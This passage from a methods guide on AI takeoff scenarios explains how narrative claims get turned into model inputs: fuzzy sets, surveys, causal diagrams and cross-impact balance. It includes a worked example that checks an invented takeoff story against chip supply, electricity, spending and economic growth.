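| Market exchange rates | 15-fold | Falls by two thirds | 5-fold |
| Purchasing power parity | 5-fold | Doesn't change | 5-fold |
| Parity for income, market rates for energy per dollar | 5-fold | Falls by two thirds | 1.7-fold |

The two consistent methods give the same energy use. Only the third method, which corrects income but keeps the old efficiency improvement, makes emissions look greatly overstated.

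Published estimates of the effect ranged widely. Bjart Holtsmark and Knut Alfsen found that it cancelled out completely in a simple model. Using a more detailed model, Warwick McKibbin and colleagues found that emissions in 2100 were 40 percent higher if incomes converged at market rates. In 2007 the IPCC concluded that the choice of exchange rate hardly affects projected emissions if modellers apply it consistently, and that assumptions about technology matter more. Castles and Henderson's criticism was still sound on income itself, which matters when judging whether a poor country could afford flood defences.

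Purchasing power parity doesn't settle the matter permanently, because statisticians revise it. *Updating the economic projections of the SSPs* (Dellink, Chateau and colleagues, 2024) kept the original storylines but updated all the data behind the OECD's projections. Its chart for Ghana and the United States marks the change of scale with factors of 2.5 and 1.3, presumably in that order. If so, Ghana's income almost doubled relative to America's even though the storyline didn't change.

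Compute has a similar problem, since a story may describe it in dollars while a model uses operations. If spending doubles while the price of an operation halves, compute grows fourfold, so a modeller who enters only the doubling will underestimate compute by half.

### Asking people for a range

Mallampalli and colleagues compare ten ways of turning narratives into model inputs. One of the quickest is for modellers to read the story, look up published studies and choose the numbers themselves. AI scenario teams mostly do something like this. The story's writers have no part in the decision, so the numbers may not match what they meant.

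The alternative is to ask the story's writers for numbers, but many people refuse to give one. In IIASA's *From story to science* (2014), Kasper Kok of Wageningen University, who led workshops for a project on Europe's fresh water, calls this step the "weakest link" between stories and models. Participants often told him that he was the expert and should know. His team therefore let them give ranges that could overlap, so the same growth rate might count as both "low" and "high".

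The method uses fuzzy sets, in which a number can belong to a category to some degree. Mallampalli and colleagues list Alcamo's five steps. The writers first describe in words how fast each driver changes. Participants say what numbers they associate with each word, and the organisers combine the answers for each word into a curve that shows how well different numbers fit it. The modellers use the curve as a range or reduce it to one value. Finally, the writers use the results to add detail to the story.

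Suppose a group gives ranges for "rapid" yearly growth in training compute, and the lowest answer is 2 times, the median 4 and the highest 9. The curve is then a triangle. Fourfold growth fits the word fully, threefold growth fits it half, and growth of 2 times or less, or 9 times or more, doesn't fit. The centre of the triangle is (2 + 4 + 9)/3, so the model's input is fivefold growth. If only one participant changes their answer, from 9 to 15, the centre moves to 7. Growth compounds, so it makes more sense to average the logarithms, which gives 4.2 before the change and 4.9 after it.

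A later European project, IMPRESSIONS, used the method for several inputs, including food imports. Based on the ranges its participants gave, a "low increase" meant 22 percent and a "high decrease" meant 63 percent. In one storyline, Europe's imports are therefore 22 percent above their 2010 level in 2025 and 2055, and 63 percent below it in 2100. In Central Asia, the participants' figures for economic growth were too extreme for the model. The participants still preferred their figures after seeing the modellers' trends, so the researchers used the highest growth the model could represent. The researchers also asked participants how confident they were, but found no obvious connection between confidence and how reasonable the figures were.

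Kok and his colleagues reported in 2015 that fuzzy sets let them produce numbers quickly and keep them fully consistent with the words. But the values still changed a lot between rounds, and the team recommends at least two rounds, preferably three. People may change their values because they learned from the model's results, or because they never had a firm number in mind. AI forecasters have the same difficulty. When Kokotajlo cut the task length required of an automated coder from three years to one, he too was revising the meaning of a phrase after seeing new evidence. A team that holds only one round should at least treat its values as provisional.

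Fuzzy sets work only for drivers that can be expressed as numbers, so they can't represent trust between Washington and Beijing. They also treat each driver separately, so if higher revenue pays for more compute, which then raises revenue, the participants' ranges won't reflect that feedback. Mallampalli and colleagues note that a team can check the inputs for consistency only after running the model.

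*Artificial intelligence drives divergent emission futures* has something close to an SSP driver table for AI, based on workshops and surveys with twelve experts. It defines "low", "medium" and "high" as the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the estimates, whereas the SSP table gives these words no fixed meaning. For AI's electricity use in 2040, the low, medium and high values are 3.2, 10.4 and 26.9 percent of the world's total electricity use in 2024. The storylines "AI Race" and "Climate-misaligned AI" use the high value, while "AI Flop" and "Climate-aligned AI" use the low one.

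One weakness is that "AI Race" uses the 80th percentile for almost every driver it sets. Unless the drivers usually rise together, that combination is much less likely than any one of those values alone.

### Quantities that a story and a model have to share

Eight quantities cover most of what a takeoff story and a model must share. The last column lists what writers and modellers easily mistake for each one.

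| Quantity | Definition | Unit | Easily mistaken for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations used to train one model | Operations | All the computing a company does |
| Total compute | Working speed of all the AI chips that a company, a country or the world has running | Operations per second, or chips of a standard type | The largest training run |
| Coding uplift | Factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers | Times (1 means no effect) | The speedup of AI research as a whole |
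| Share of tasks automated | Share of all labour, weighted by pay, that AI does without a person | Percent | What AI could do, or a benchmark score |
| Adoption | Share of the work AI could affect for which people use it | Percent | Share of firms that use any AI |
| Investment | Yearly spending on chips and data centres, with research listed separately | Dollars a year at constant prices | Commitments that cover many years |
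| Electricity | Energy that AI data centres use in a year, including cooling | Terawatt-hours a year | Power in gigawatts, or all data centres |
| Output | GDP after inflation | Constant dollars a year | Growth in a single year |

#### Compute

Suppose a company's chips carry out 10^21 operations a second, or about 3 × 10^28 a year. Training a model on a quarter of the chips for four months takes 2.6 × 10^27 operations. If the company trains its next model on half the chips for eight months, training compute quadruples without any new chips.

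A modeller who reads this as a fourfold rise in total compute will also quadruple the compute for experiments and for running AI workers, although in the story less compute would be left for both than before. The writer should therefore give total compute, the largest training run's share of it, and the length of that run.

#### Capability and automated work

Benchmark tasks have clear instructions and a reliable way to grade the answer. Much of a job has neither, so an AI that scores 90 percent on a coding benchmark may be able to do far less than 90 percent of a programmer's work. Threshold 2030, a conference on AI and the economy, used a scenario in which AI beats people at 95 percent of "well-scoped" tasks but still can't combine tasks or handle varied responsibilities as well as people. In that scenario, 95 percent would be the wrong figure for the share of work AI can do.

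Even when AI is able to do a task, automation also depends on whether people use it and whether it works alone. In the substantial scenario of *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, AI affects 30 percent of labour tasks, people use it for 40 percent of that work, and it works alone in 75 percent of those uses, so 9 percent of tasks are automated (0.30 × 0.40 × 0.75). If a modeller reads in a story that AI has "automated 30 percent of work" and enters 30 percent as the share AI affects, the model will include less than a third of the automation in the story.

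Adoption figures need similar care. In late 2025, 18 percent of American firms used AI, and they employed 32 percent of workers. The Anthropic Institute starts its model with adoption at 10 percent, because firms that use AI do so for few tasks and only some of the time. It also starts with a cautious gain from each use, 35 to 57 percent, based on field trials and experience at leading firms. An estimate from conversations with Anthropic's Claude implies a much larger gain, with people working about five times as fast.

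Treating coding uplift as the speedup in AI research would be a similar mistake, since the rough conversions for Anthropic paired a coding uplift of 7 with AI research only 1.7 times as fast.

#### Money and electricity

AI investment in *GATE* goes to chips and research, while capital in the Anthropic Institute's model includes office buildings, so a figure from one can't be used as an input to the other.

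*Artificial intelligence drives divergent emission futures* shows how to convert a yearly electricity total into the size of the data centres in gigawatts. Its median for 2030 is 1,395 terawatt-hours, which, divided by the 8,760 hours in a year, gives an average of 159 gigawatts. Chips and other computing equipment use 145 gigawatts of this if the sites are very efficient and about 100 if they are inefficient, and cooling and other needs use the rest. A story that mentions "150 gigawatts of AI" should specify whether that is total power or computing power alone, and whether the data centres run at full power all year.

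Output figures are easy to misquote because several can be correct for the same run. In the Institute's extreme scenario, GDP is 32 percent higher than in a world without AI and 40 percent higher than in mid-2026.

A short record for each input prevents most of these errors. It should contain the sentence in the story that the input comes from, its definition, unit and date, the range considered, and the name of whoever chose the value. Others can then reproduce the translation, and when the forecast changes, the team can see which sentences to rewrite.

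### How the Anthropic Institute turned a survey into inputs

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* gives an unusually complete record of how survey answers became model inputs, listing the value assigned to every possible answer. The survey was the Anthropic Institute's poll of American adults, which the polling company Morning Consult ran in August 2026. To measure expectations about AI capability, it asked when AI would do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, from writing routine business emails to making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize.

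| Model input for 2030 | How the Institute calculated it | Median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour tasks that AI affects | Share of the eight tasks AI will do, times 95%, times cognitive work's 62% share of labour | 44% | 20–59% |
| Share of that work done with AI | Midpoint of the chosen band, such as 37% for "25–49%" | 40% | 22–61% |
| Uses in which AI works alone | Average over five tasks: 1 if AI does it alone, ½ if workers check, 0 if workers do most of it | 47% | 25–65% |
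| Productivity gain where people use AI | Speedup implied by the time a task takes with AI, or zero if AI is slower | 55% | 9–177% |
| Time for a displaced worker to find a job in a new occupation | Moving between occupations gets harder in proportion to the wait, with three months as normal | 8 months | 5–20 months |

The Institute ran the model separately on each person's answers, which kept each person's combination of views together. Running it once on the five medians would have lost those combinations. This matters because opinions are split. About 30 percent of people thought AI saves no time even on tasks that suit it, while 49 percent thought it at least halves the time. Similarly, 39 percent expected AI to make Nobel-level discoveries by 2030, and 40 percent said it never would.

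This conversion is repeatable but not necessarily accurate. Each of the eight tasks adds the same 12 percent of cognitive work, so expecting AI to write routine emails produces the same increase as expecting it to win a Nobel Prize. Yet office workers spend far more time on emails than on prizewinning research.

The productivity question is about how much time people save on a task that suits today's AI, but the Institute uses the answer as the gain for 2030. If AI improves in the meantime, the input is too low.

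The choice of survey question can affect the results more than the choice of scenario. The survey also asked employed people what share of their working hours would go to tasks that AI could do about as well as they can by 2030. The median answer in cognitive occupations was 27 percent, compared with 71 percent of cognitive work based on the eight tasks. Using 27 percent would lower the share of all labour tasks that AI affects from 44 to 17 percent, which is less than in the Institute's modest scenario. With the other medians unchanged, the direct productivity gain, before any extra capital, would fall from 4.6 to 1.8 percent.

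The Institute notes that this pattern is common in surveys about new technology. People may overrate AI at jobs they don't know, or overrate how special their own work is. A team could run the model with both figures and see whether the story's plot still works.

### Causal diagrams at Threshold 2030

Surveys and fuzzy sets give values for separate inputs, but a story also contains causal links. Metaculus and the research organisation Convergence Analysis tried to record these links at Threshold 2030, held in Boston in October 2024. They brought together 30 economists, AI policy experts and forecasters, and gave them three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the mildest, AI is a better version of 2024's chatbots. In the strongest, it outperforms people at all cognitive work and can replace them in nearly every job.

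On the first day, the participants wrote about what each scenario would do to the economy. On the second, five groups drew causal diagrams for productivity, the spread of AI, inequality, developing countries and quality of life. The diagrams connect measurable quantities to intermediate causes and then to economic results. For example, one chain links the median length of a clinical trial to the regulation of AI in drug testing, and then to productivity across the economy. The groups also predicted the values of their measurable quantities in the strongest scenario.

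A diagram like this helps with reproducibility, because a critic can point to a missing arrow. It helps less with converting the story into model inputs, because an arrow from regulation to productivity doesn't show whether halving the length of trials adds 0.1 or 2 percent to output. Mallampalli and colleagues explain that a team has to turn such a diagram into a model of quantities that build up and flow over time, and then estimate a number for each link. The conference produced the diagrams and some values, but not a working model.

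The conference's organisers asked participants to forecast what they really expected, not what would happen in any of the scenarios. The group forecast 9 percent fewer programmers by 2030, 6 percent more physicians and only a small rise in world unemployment. But when participants wrote about the strongest scenario, they described unemployment as high as 40 percent. A modeller who used the forecasts as inputs for that scenario would combine AI that can do almost every job with a nearly normal labour market.

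## A worked example: one takeoff story checked with numbers

The story below is an invention, and serves only to illustrate the procedure.

> In spring 2028 the leading AI company automates its coding. By the end of 2029 AI does all of the company's AI research as well. AI does half of the world's cognitive work by 2030, and in 2031 world output grows 30 percent.

The story leaves out chips, electricity and money, so the check has to work out how much of each it needs.

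### Step one: list the claims

| Claim | Quantity | Value | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company automates its coding | Coding uplift | 20 | May 2028 |
| The company automates its AI research | Share of that research AI does without people | 100% | December 2029 |
| AI does half of cognitive work | Share of all labour tasks automated | 31% | December 2030 |
| Output grows 30 percent | World GDP after inflation | +30% | December 2030 to December 2031 |

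The first row uses Kokotajlo's simple uplift rule with his August 2026 inputs. In November, Lifland and colleagues forecast earlier dates for both automation milestones, so the story is slow compared with the latest forecasts.

The 31 percent is half of 62 percent, the share of American labour that is cognitive work. It is probably too high for the world, because a larger share of workers in poorer countries do physical work. "By 2030" could mean by January or by December of that year. If it means December, growth in 2031 has to come mainly from the work AI takes over during 2031.

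### Step two: check the compute

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, whose data end in mid-2026. If that growth continued for the three and a half years to the end of 2029, the computing power sold each quarter would be about 25 times its mid-2026 level (2.5^3.5).

That figure is for new chips, but a company also uses the chips it already has. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. This stock tripled during 2025, so chipmakers sold about 13 million H100-equivalents that year. If yearly sales keep growing 2.5-fold, the stock will reach about 870 million at the end of 2029, 26 times its level in mid-2026. Stock and sales grow almost equally fast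 here because recent sales always make up most of the stock. If sales levelled off, the stock would still grow for years.

A small change in the growth rate changes the result a lot. Epoch AI earlier estimated that total capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the increase would be 65-fold instead of 25-fold. At 2-fold a year, it would be only 11-fold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a slowdown since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chips show up in the sales figures.

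Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures compute by each chip's specified peak speed. It counts chips that are not yet installed or already retired, but leaves out smaller manufacturers. The measure also doesn't account for software and understates recent gains in running AI agents. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute grew 2.6-fold. The 2.6-fold figure suits claims about training, and the 4.6-fold figure suits claims about how many AI workers exist.

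#### The leading company's share

OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, after roughly quadrupling its compute in each of the two previous years. Four more years at that pace would give it 435 million, half of all the AI chips sold by then. The story therefore has to include either a company that takes over most of the industry or one whose compute grows more slowly. A fifth of the world's chips would be about 170 million, or 100 times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

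Training compute raises the same problem. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts growth in training compute for leading language models at 5-fold a year, or 280-fold over three and a half years. The supply of new chips grows only 25-fold in that time, so the largest training run would have to use eleven times as large a share of them or last longer. Companies have some room for this, since final training runs account for less than a quarter of research computing spending at OpenAI and two Chinese developers.

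#### Enough chips for half of cognitive work?

According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the AI chips shipped through 2027 could have enough memory to run 33 to 171 million agents at once, using the most capable models. An agent that never stops works about four times as many hours as a person with a 40-hour week. If the agents work at human speed, they could do the work of 140 to 720 million people.

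Suppose a billion people do cognitive work, so half of that work takes 500 million people. Under the upper estimate, the chips of 2027 are enough to replace them. Under the lower estimate, there are enough chips by the end of 2029, when the stock is six times as large. Dean reached a similar order of magnitude for *AI 2027*. He expected one company to run a million superintelligent AIs at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027, using 6 percent of its compute. So the third claim requires AI that can do the work, but not chip sales that keep growing 2.5-fold a year.

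### Step three: derive the electricity

Running every AI chip sold through 2025 at full power would take about 30 gigawatts. Epoch AI gets this figure by adding up the chips' rated power and multiplying by 2.5 to allow for servers, cooling and other equipment.

Newer chips deliver more compute per watt. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, OpenAI's data centre power rose 9.5-fold, from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts, while its compute rose 17-fold. Compute per watt therefore rose about 1.34-fold a year. At that rate, the power needed for each year's new chips grows 1.87-fold a year (2.5/1.34). The starting point is the chips sold in 2025, which by the same rule account for about 17 of the 30 gigawatts.

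| Year | New chips (million H100-equivalents) | All chips sold by year-end (million H100-equivalents) | Power to run them all (gigawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 13 | 20 | 30 |
| 2026 | 33 | 53 | 62 |
| 2027 | 83 | 137 | 123 |
| 2028 | 208 | 345 | 235 |
| 2029 | 521 | 866 | 446 |

The story's first date looks realistic. OpenAI internally forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, about a tenth of the world total in the table. A leading company could therefore have that much a few months before it automates coding.

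The 446 gigawatts at the end of 2029, however, would require about 360 sites the size of today's largest AI data centre, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the computing equipment there can draw 1,037 megawatts, or about 1.2 gigawatts with cooling. The story would need more than 160 sites the size of Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, the largest under construction, which should reach 2,263 megawatts of computing equipment in 2028.

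Forecasts of electricity use are far below this. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects all data centres together to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 108 gigawatts, up from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. The story's chips would use 3,900 terawatt-hours a year at full power. Even at half power on average, they would use twice the IEA's 2030 figure. The chips sold in 2029 alone could add 1,840 terawatt-hours a year. In *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*, the IEA expects the whole world's electricity consumption to rise by only 2,100 terawatt-hours between 2025 and 2027.

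ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites a higher projection from RAND, of 68 gigawatts for AI data centres by 2027 and up to 327 gigawatts by 2030. Even the 2030 figure is below the story's total for 2029.

The United States would be affected most, since about 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up there, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At the same share, it would need about 320 of the 446 gigawatts. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, thinks American AI data centres could reach 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade, and notes that all of American industry used an average of 120 gigawatts in 2025.

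The story is still possible. Electricity costs little compared with chips, so companies that can pay for the chips can usually pay for power too. Ostrovsky cites xAI, which used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt site online in 122 days. The American grid could also free up 76 gigawatts for data centres, about a quarter of the 320, if they cut their yearly use by 0.25 percent by partly shutting down at peak times.

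Timing is a harder constraint. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in just under two years. By early 2028, builders would have to start on many of the sites needed in late 2029, before the company in the story has automated its coding. Someone would have to order hundreds of gigawatts of capacity based on a forecast, and the story doesn't include anyone doing so.

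### Step four: derive the spending

Epoch AI estimates that compute per dollar spent on chips rose about 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025. If that continues, 2.5-fold annual growth in new chips requires spending to grow 1.68-fold a year (2.5/1.49). World spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, so it would be about $1.7 trillion in 2027, $2.8 trillion in 2028 and $4.7 trillion in 2029. Across Epoch AI's 90 percent range for growth in compute per dollar, the 2029 figure runs from $3.4 trillion to $6.2 trillion.

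A second estimate starts from power. Epoch AI puts the cost of New Carlisle at $35 billion for about 1.1 gigawatts, or $32 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, the 32 gigawatts the world adds in 2026 would cost $1 trillion, which agrees with the first estimate, and the 210 gigawatts added in 2029 would cost $6.7 trillion. The two estimates differ in 2029 because the second assumes a constant cost per gigawatt.

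A trillion dollars is almost 1 percent of world output today. If world output is $120 trillion in 2029, the world in this story spends 4 to 6 percent of it on AI infrastructure. The planner in *GATE* would spend far more, but actual companies already have trouble paying for the build-out themselves. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that five large technology companies invested more than $400 billion that year and will invest 75 percent more in 2026. By June 2026, Epoch AI estimated that investment by five such companies was on track to exceed their operating cash flow within months. Lenders and outside investors would have to fund much of the remaining growth.

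Those investors will want revenue. Spending from 2026 to 2029 adds up to about $10 trillion. If the equipment lasts five years, AI companies and their customers have to cover $2 trillion in 2030, before electricity, staff and profit. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $45 billion a year in May 2026. To earn the $2 trillion by itself in 2030, it would have to grow about 2.5-fold a year, compared with tenfold in 2025.

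If the third claim holds, AI revenue could help fund the spending. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so 31 percent of their work is worth about $15 trillion. AI companies that charged a fifth of that would take in $3 trillion a year. Competition keeps cutting prices, though, so they may not be able to charge that much. Epoch AI finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. Most of the $10 trillion is also spent before AI does half of cognitive work, and so before this revenue arrives.

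Anthropic's spending on compute can't keep growing at its current rate through 2029. It is growing 4-fold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it would be about $3.6 trillion a year by the end of 2029, nearly as much as the whole world invests in the story. Epoch AI likewise concludes that once the leading companies use most of the world's chips, 4-fold growth would require investment to more than double every year, which is feasible only if AI makes the economy grow much faster.

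### Step five: test the growth

An AI that does half of cognitive work can presumably do more than half. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, which happens to fit this assumption, AI affects half of all labour tasks and people use it for 48 percent of cognitive work.

With default settings, *GATE* reaches 30 percent growth at about this level of automation, so the story just about passes. For the same amount of AI, the Institute's model produces only half the growth in the story. *GATE*'s result also depends on investing about a quarter of world output in AI from the start, but the figure in step four was only 4 to 6 percent.

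As another check, the table uses the weak-link formula to estimate the most that AI could add to output in 2031 if it starts the year doing half of cognitive work. The calculation assumes that AI is free and that buildings and machines keep pace. "Workers move" means that everyone AI displaces, before or during 2031, is doing one of the tasks that AI has not taken over.

| AI's share of cognitive work in 2031 | Elasticity 0.5, workers stay | Elasticity 0.5, workers move | Elasticity 0.2, workers stay | Elasticity 0.2, workers move |
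|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from half to three quarters | 29% | 66% | 7% | 37% |
| Rises from half to all | 82% | 230% | 16% | 111% |

When AI's share of cognitive work rises from half to three quarters, the tasks left to people shrink from 69 to 53.5 percent of all tasks. If workers don't move between tasks and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, output is multiplied by 0.69/0.535, or 1.29. With an elasticity of 0.2, that ratio is raised to the power 0.25, so output is multiplied by only 1.07.

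So if tasks are strong complements and displaced workers don't change jobs, cognitive AI can't produce 30 percent growth in 2031, because food, housing and nursing would limit growth in the rest of the economy. Even if AI took over all remaining cognitive work within the year, that would raise output by 16 percent, or about 20 percent including ordinary growth of 3 percent.

With an elasticity of 0.2, the claim holds only if many displaced workers find other work within months. That is a demanding assumption, because the Institute's extreme scenario leaves almost 18 percent of cognitive workers unemployed. Even then, the growth can't last, because cognitive work runs out.

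### Two repairs

Both repairs keep the first three claims but slow the growth in chips, so that new capacity doubles each year from 2027 instead of growing 2.5-fold. The stock at the end of 2029 is 520 million H100-equivalents, running it takes 290 gigawatts, and spending in 2029 is about $2.4 trillion, or 2 percent of world output. The electricity use is still well above the IEA's forecast but within RAND's upper figure. By the lower estimate of agents per chip, the chips can still do half of cognitive work. A takeoff model would give later dates with fewer chips, so a team should rerun it, but the November forecasts put automated research about two years earlier than the story does, which leaves room for some delay.

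#### With robots

Robots can't make the story's 2031 date plausible. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) starts from the roughly 16,000 humanoid robots that factories made in 2025 and considers what would happen if demand surged at the end of 2027 because robots could suddenly do most manual work. It estimates that by the end of 2030, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year and plausibly 5 to 10 million. New factories take at least six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Factories now make enough precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb, for only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

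If robot production starts 2031 at 10 million a year, the top of the plausible range, and doubles during the year, factories would make about 14 million robots that year. If each robot works around the clock and replaces three people, and two billion people do physical work, these robots would add about 2 percent to the world's physical labour.

Once AI does all cognitive work for free, output grows in proportion to physical work, so 30 percent growth requires adding about 600 million workers, or 200 million robots, in a year. In the story, robots become capable only after AI has automated AI research, so demand for them surges in early 2030 and production reaches 10 million a year in early 2033. Growth then reaches 30 percent in 2035 if production doubles every six months, or around 2038 if it doubles every year.

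Doubling every six months is about as fast as American tank production grew in the Second World War. Robots that build robots might sustain that pace for longer, but Denain and Rivière leave them out.

The cost depends on how quickly robots get cheaper. Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* puts today's price at about $100,000 and assumes that it falls 20 percent with each doubling of production, as happened with solar energy. Going from 10,000 robots a year to 200 million takes 14 doublings, after which a robot costs about $4,000 and the year's production costs $0.8 trillion. In other industries the decline has been as small as 5 percent per doubling, which would raise the cost of that year's production to $9.6 trillion.

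> The leading company automates its coding in May 2028 and its AI research in December 2029. Early in 2030 its models learn to control robots well enough for most manual work, but hardly any factory can build the robots. The first large plants open in China later that year. World output grows 10 percent in 2031, almost all of it from office work, while builders and nurses get large pay rises. By early 2033 factories are making 10 million humanoids a year, and the robots start to build gear factories. In 2035 world output grows 30 percent.

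#### With slower growth

The other way to fix the story is to keep AI limited to cognitive work and drop the 30 percent figure. With an elasticity of 0.2 and workers who do not move to other work, AI adds 7 percent in 2031, and ordinary growth brings the total to about 10 percent. When AI takes over the last quarter of cognitive work, it adds another 9 percent, which this example spreads over two years.

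> The leading company automates its coding in May 2028 and its AI research in December 2029. Grid connections run late, so chip sales only double each year. AI does half of cognitive work at the end of 2030 and three quarters a year later. World output grows 10 percent in 2031, 7 or 8 percent in each of the next two years, and about 3 percent after that. Former office workers apply for manual jobs in huge numbers, and governments argue over who should pay to retrain them.

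The story includes its last sentence because of the table in step five. Moving displaced workers raises AI's contribution in 2031 from 7 to as much as 37 percent, a bigger difference than any other choice makes in this version. A writer who began with the AI company would probably have left out retraining.

### The record

The last two columns give the changes. "Same" means the same value as in the first version.

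| Claim | First version | Check | Sources | With robots | Slower growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coding | May 2028 | Later than the newest forecasts; power already in company plans | Kokotajlo; Lifland and colleagues; Epoch AI | Same | Same |
| Automated AI research | December 2029 | Later than the newest forecasts; rerun with fewer chips | Lifland and colleagues | Same | Same |
| Growth in new chips | 2.5-fold a year (unstated) | More than the third claim needs | Epoch AI; Epoch AI | 2-fold from 2027 | 2-fold from 2027 |
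| Power for AI, end of 2029 | 446 GW (unstated) | Above every forecast found | Epoch AI; IEA; ITU | 290 GW | 290 GW |
| AI investment in 2029 | $4.7 trillion (unstated) | Possible with outside money and fast revenue growth | Epoch AI; IEA | $2.4 trillion | $2.4 trillion |
| Cognitive work AI does, end of 2030 | Half | Enough chips if AI is able; American share of cognitive work used for the world | Epoch AI; Anthropic Institute | Same | Same |
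| Humanoids made per year | None | Too few by 2031 to matter | Denain and Rivière | 10 million in early 2033, over 200 million in 2035 | None |
| World growth in 2031 | 30% | Fails at elasticity 0.2 unless workers move | *GATE*; Anthropic Institute; weak-link formula | 10%, then 30% in 2035 | 10%, then falling to 3% |

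## Testing whether story and model contradict themselves or each other

The checks in the worked example compared a story with outside facts, such as how many chips manufacturers sell. A scenario can pass those checks and still have internal faults, each of which needs a different test: its events may conflict with one another, the model's code may differ from what its authors intended, or companies in the story may sell more than anyone can afford.

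### Do the story's assumptions fit together?

Most teams check for contradictions through discussion, as the Centre for Future Generations did when it excluded combinations it found implausible. Discussion gets harder as a story grows, because every new factor can affect all the others. Cross-impact balance breaks the question into many small judgements, which a computer then adds up. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (2009), by the method's inventor, Weimer-Jehle, explains how it works.

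Experts first list the factors that matter and give each factor a few possible states. For every pair of factors, they score how much each state of one promotes or hinders each state of the other, usually from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes). To test a combination of states, the analyst adds up the scores that each possible state of a factor receives from the other factors. The combination is consistent if every factor is in its highest-scoring state, with ties allowed:

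Σᵢ C(zᵢ → zⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ C(zᵢ → l), for every factor j and every state l that j could have

Here zⱼ is the state of factor j in the combination being tested, and C(zᵢ → l) is the score for the effect of factor i's state on state l.

This AI example uses invented scores and three factors, each with two possible states: chip investment booms or stalls, AI does or doesn't automate AI research, and governments race each other or agree on limits. A positive score in the table favours the state in the column heading, and a negative score favours the opposite state by the same amount.

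| Effect of | On a boom in chip investment | On automated AI research | On a race between governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment booms | – | +2 | +1 |
| Investment stalls | – | −2 | −1 |
| AI research is automated | +3 | – | +2 |
| AI research is not automated | −2 | – | −1 |
| Governments race | +1 | +1 | – |
| Governments agree on limits | −2 | −1 | – |

The three factors have eight possible combinations, and only two of them are consistent:

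| Investment | AI research | Governments | Total for a boom | Total for automation | Total for a race | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booms | Automated | Race | +4 | +3 | +3 | Yes |
| Booms | Automated | Limits | +1 | +1 | +3 | No |
| Booms | Not automated | Race | −1 | +3 | 0 | No |
| Booms | Not automated | Limits | −4 | +1 | 0 | No |
| Stalls | Automated | Race | +4 | −1 | +1 | No |
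| Stalls | Automated | Limits | +1 | −3 | +1 | No |
| Stalls | Not automated | Race | −1 | −1 | −2 | No |
| Stalls | Not automated | Limits | −4 | −3 | −2 | Yes |

In the second row, investment and research both fit, but the government outcome doesn't. The boom (+1) and automated research (+2) push governments towards a race, yet in the story they agree on limits. The story is still possible, but it needs a cause from outside the three factors, such as a serious accident, and the author can use the table to see where to add it.

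Correcting one contradiction can create others. In Weimer-Jehle's example, five people influence one another's opinions, and only 2 of the 243 possible combinations of opinions are consistent. He starts from a combination in which two people hold opinions that don't fit the influences on them. Once those two opinions are changed, other people's opinions no longer fit, and after five rounds of changes each person's opinion differs from their original one. An author who corrects one chapter of a scenario may likewise have to rewrite the rest.

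The best-known test of a published scenario set with this method examined the SRES climate scenarios. Schweizer and Kriegler (2012), in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, scored the four SRES storylines for consistency, then used the method to build and rank a very large number of other combinations of the same factors. The four storylines varied widely in consistency, and the ranking showed that SRES under-represented futures with highly carbon-intensive development.

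That is a serious gap, because many researchers used the set as the range of possible emissions. It more likely arose because the SRES storylines left much of the choice of fuels to the modellers than because of a lack of effort, given the size of the team. The finding is evidence that SRES needed another storyline, but it doesn't show that the world was heading for that future, since a consistent future isn't necessarily a probable one.

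### How far the scores depend on the judges

A second judge might agree with every score in the AI example except one. If this judge thinks that automated AI research would frighten governments into agreeing on limits, they would score its effect on a race at −2 instead of +2. That single change would make the combination of boom, automation and race inconsistent, and the combination of boom, automation and limits consistent.

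Weimer-Jehle, Vögele and colleagues (2020) collected researchers' experiences with cross-impact balance in *Socio-technical energy scenarios*. One problem they found is that the judges' worldviews can influence the results. They cite the scenario researcher Kemp-Benedict's warning that this happens with many forecasting techniques, but that the formal procedure of cross-impact balance makes the influence easy to miss. A group's agreed score may also just reflect a majority vote or who has the most power in the room. If the judges seriously disagree, a team may have to run the analysis separately for each view.

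Because experts score factors in pairs, the method also has trouble with effects that depend on a third factor. Automated research might lead to a race if China is close behind and to limits if China is far behind. If so, both judges are partly right. Adding China's position as a fourth factor doesn't fully solve this, because the method adds up influences and can't easily represent one factor reversing the effect of another.

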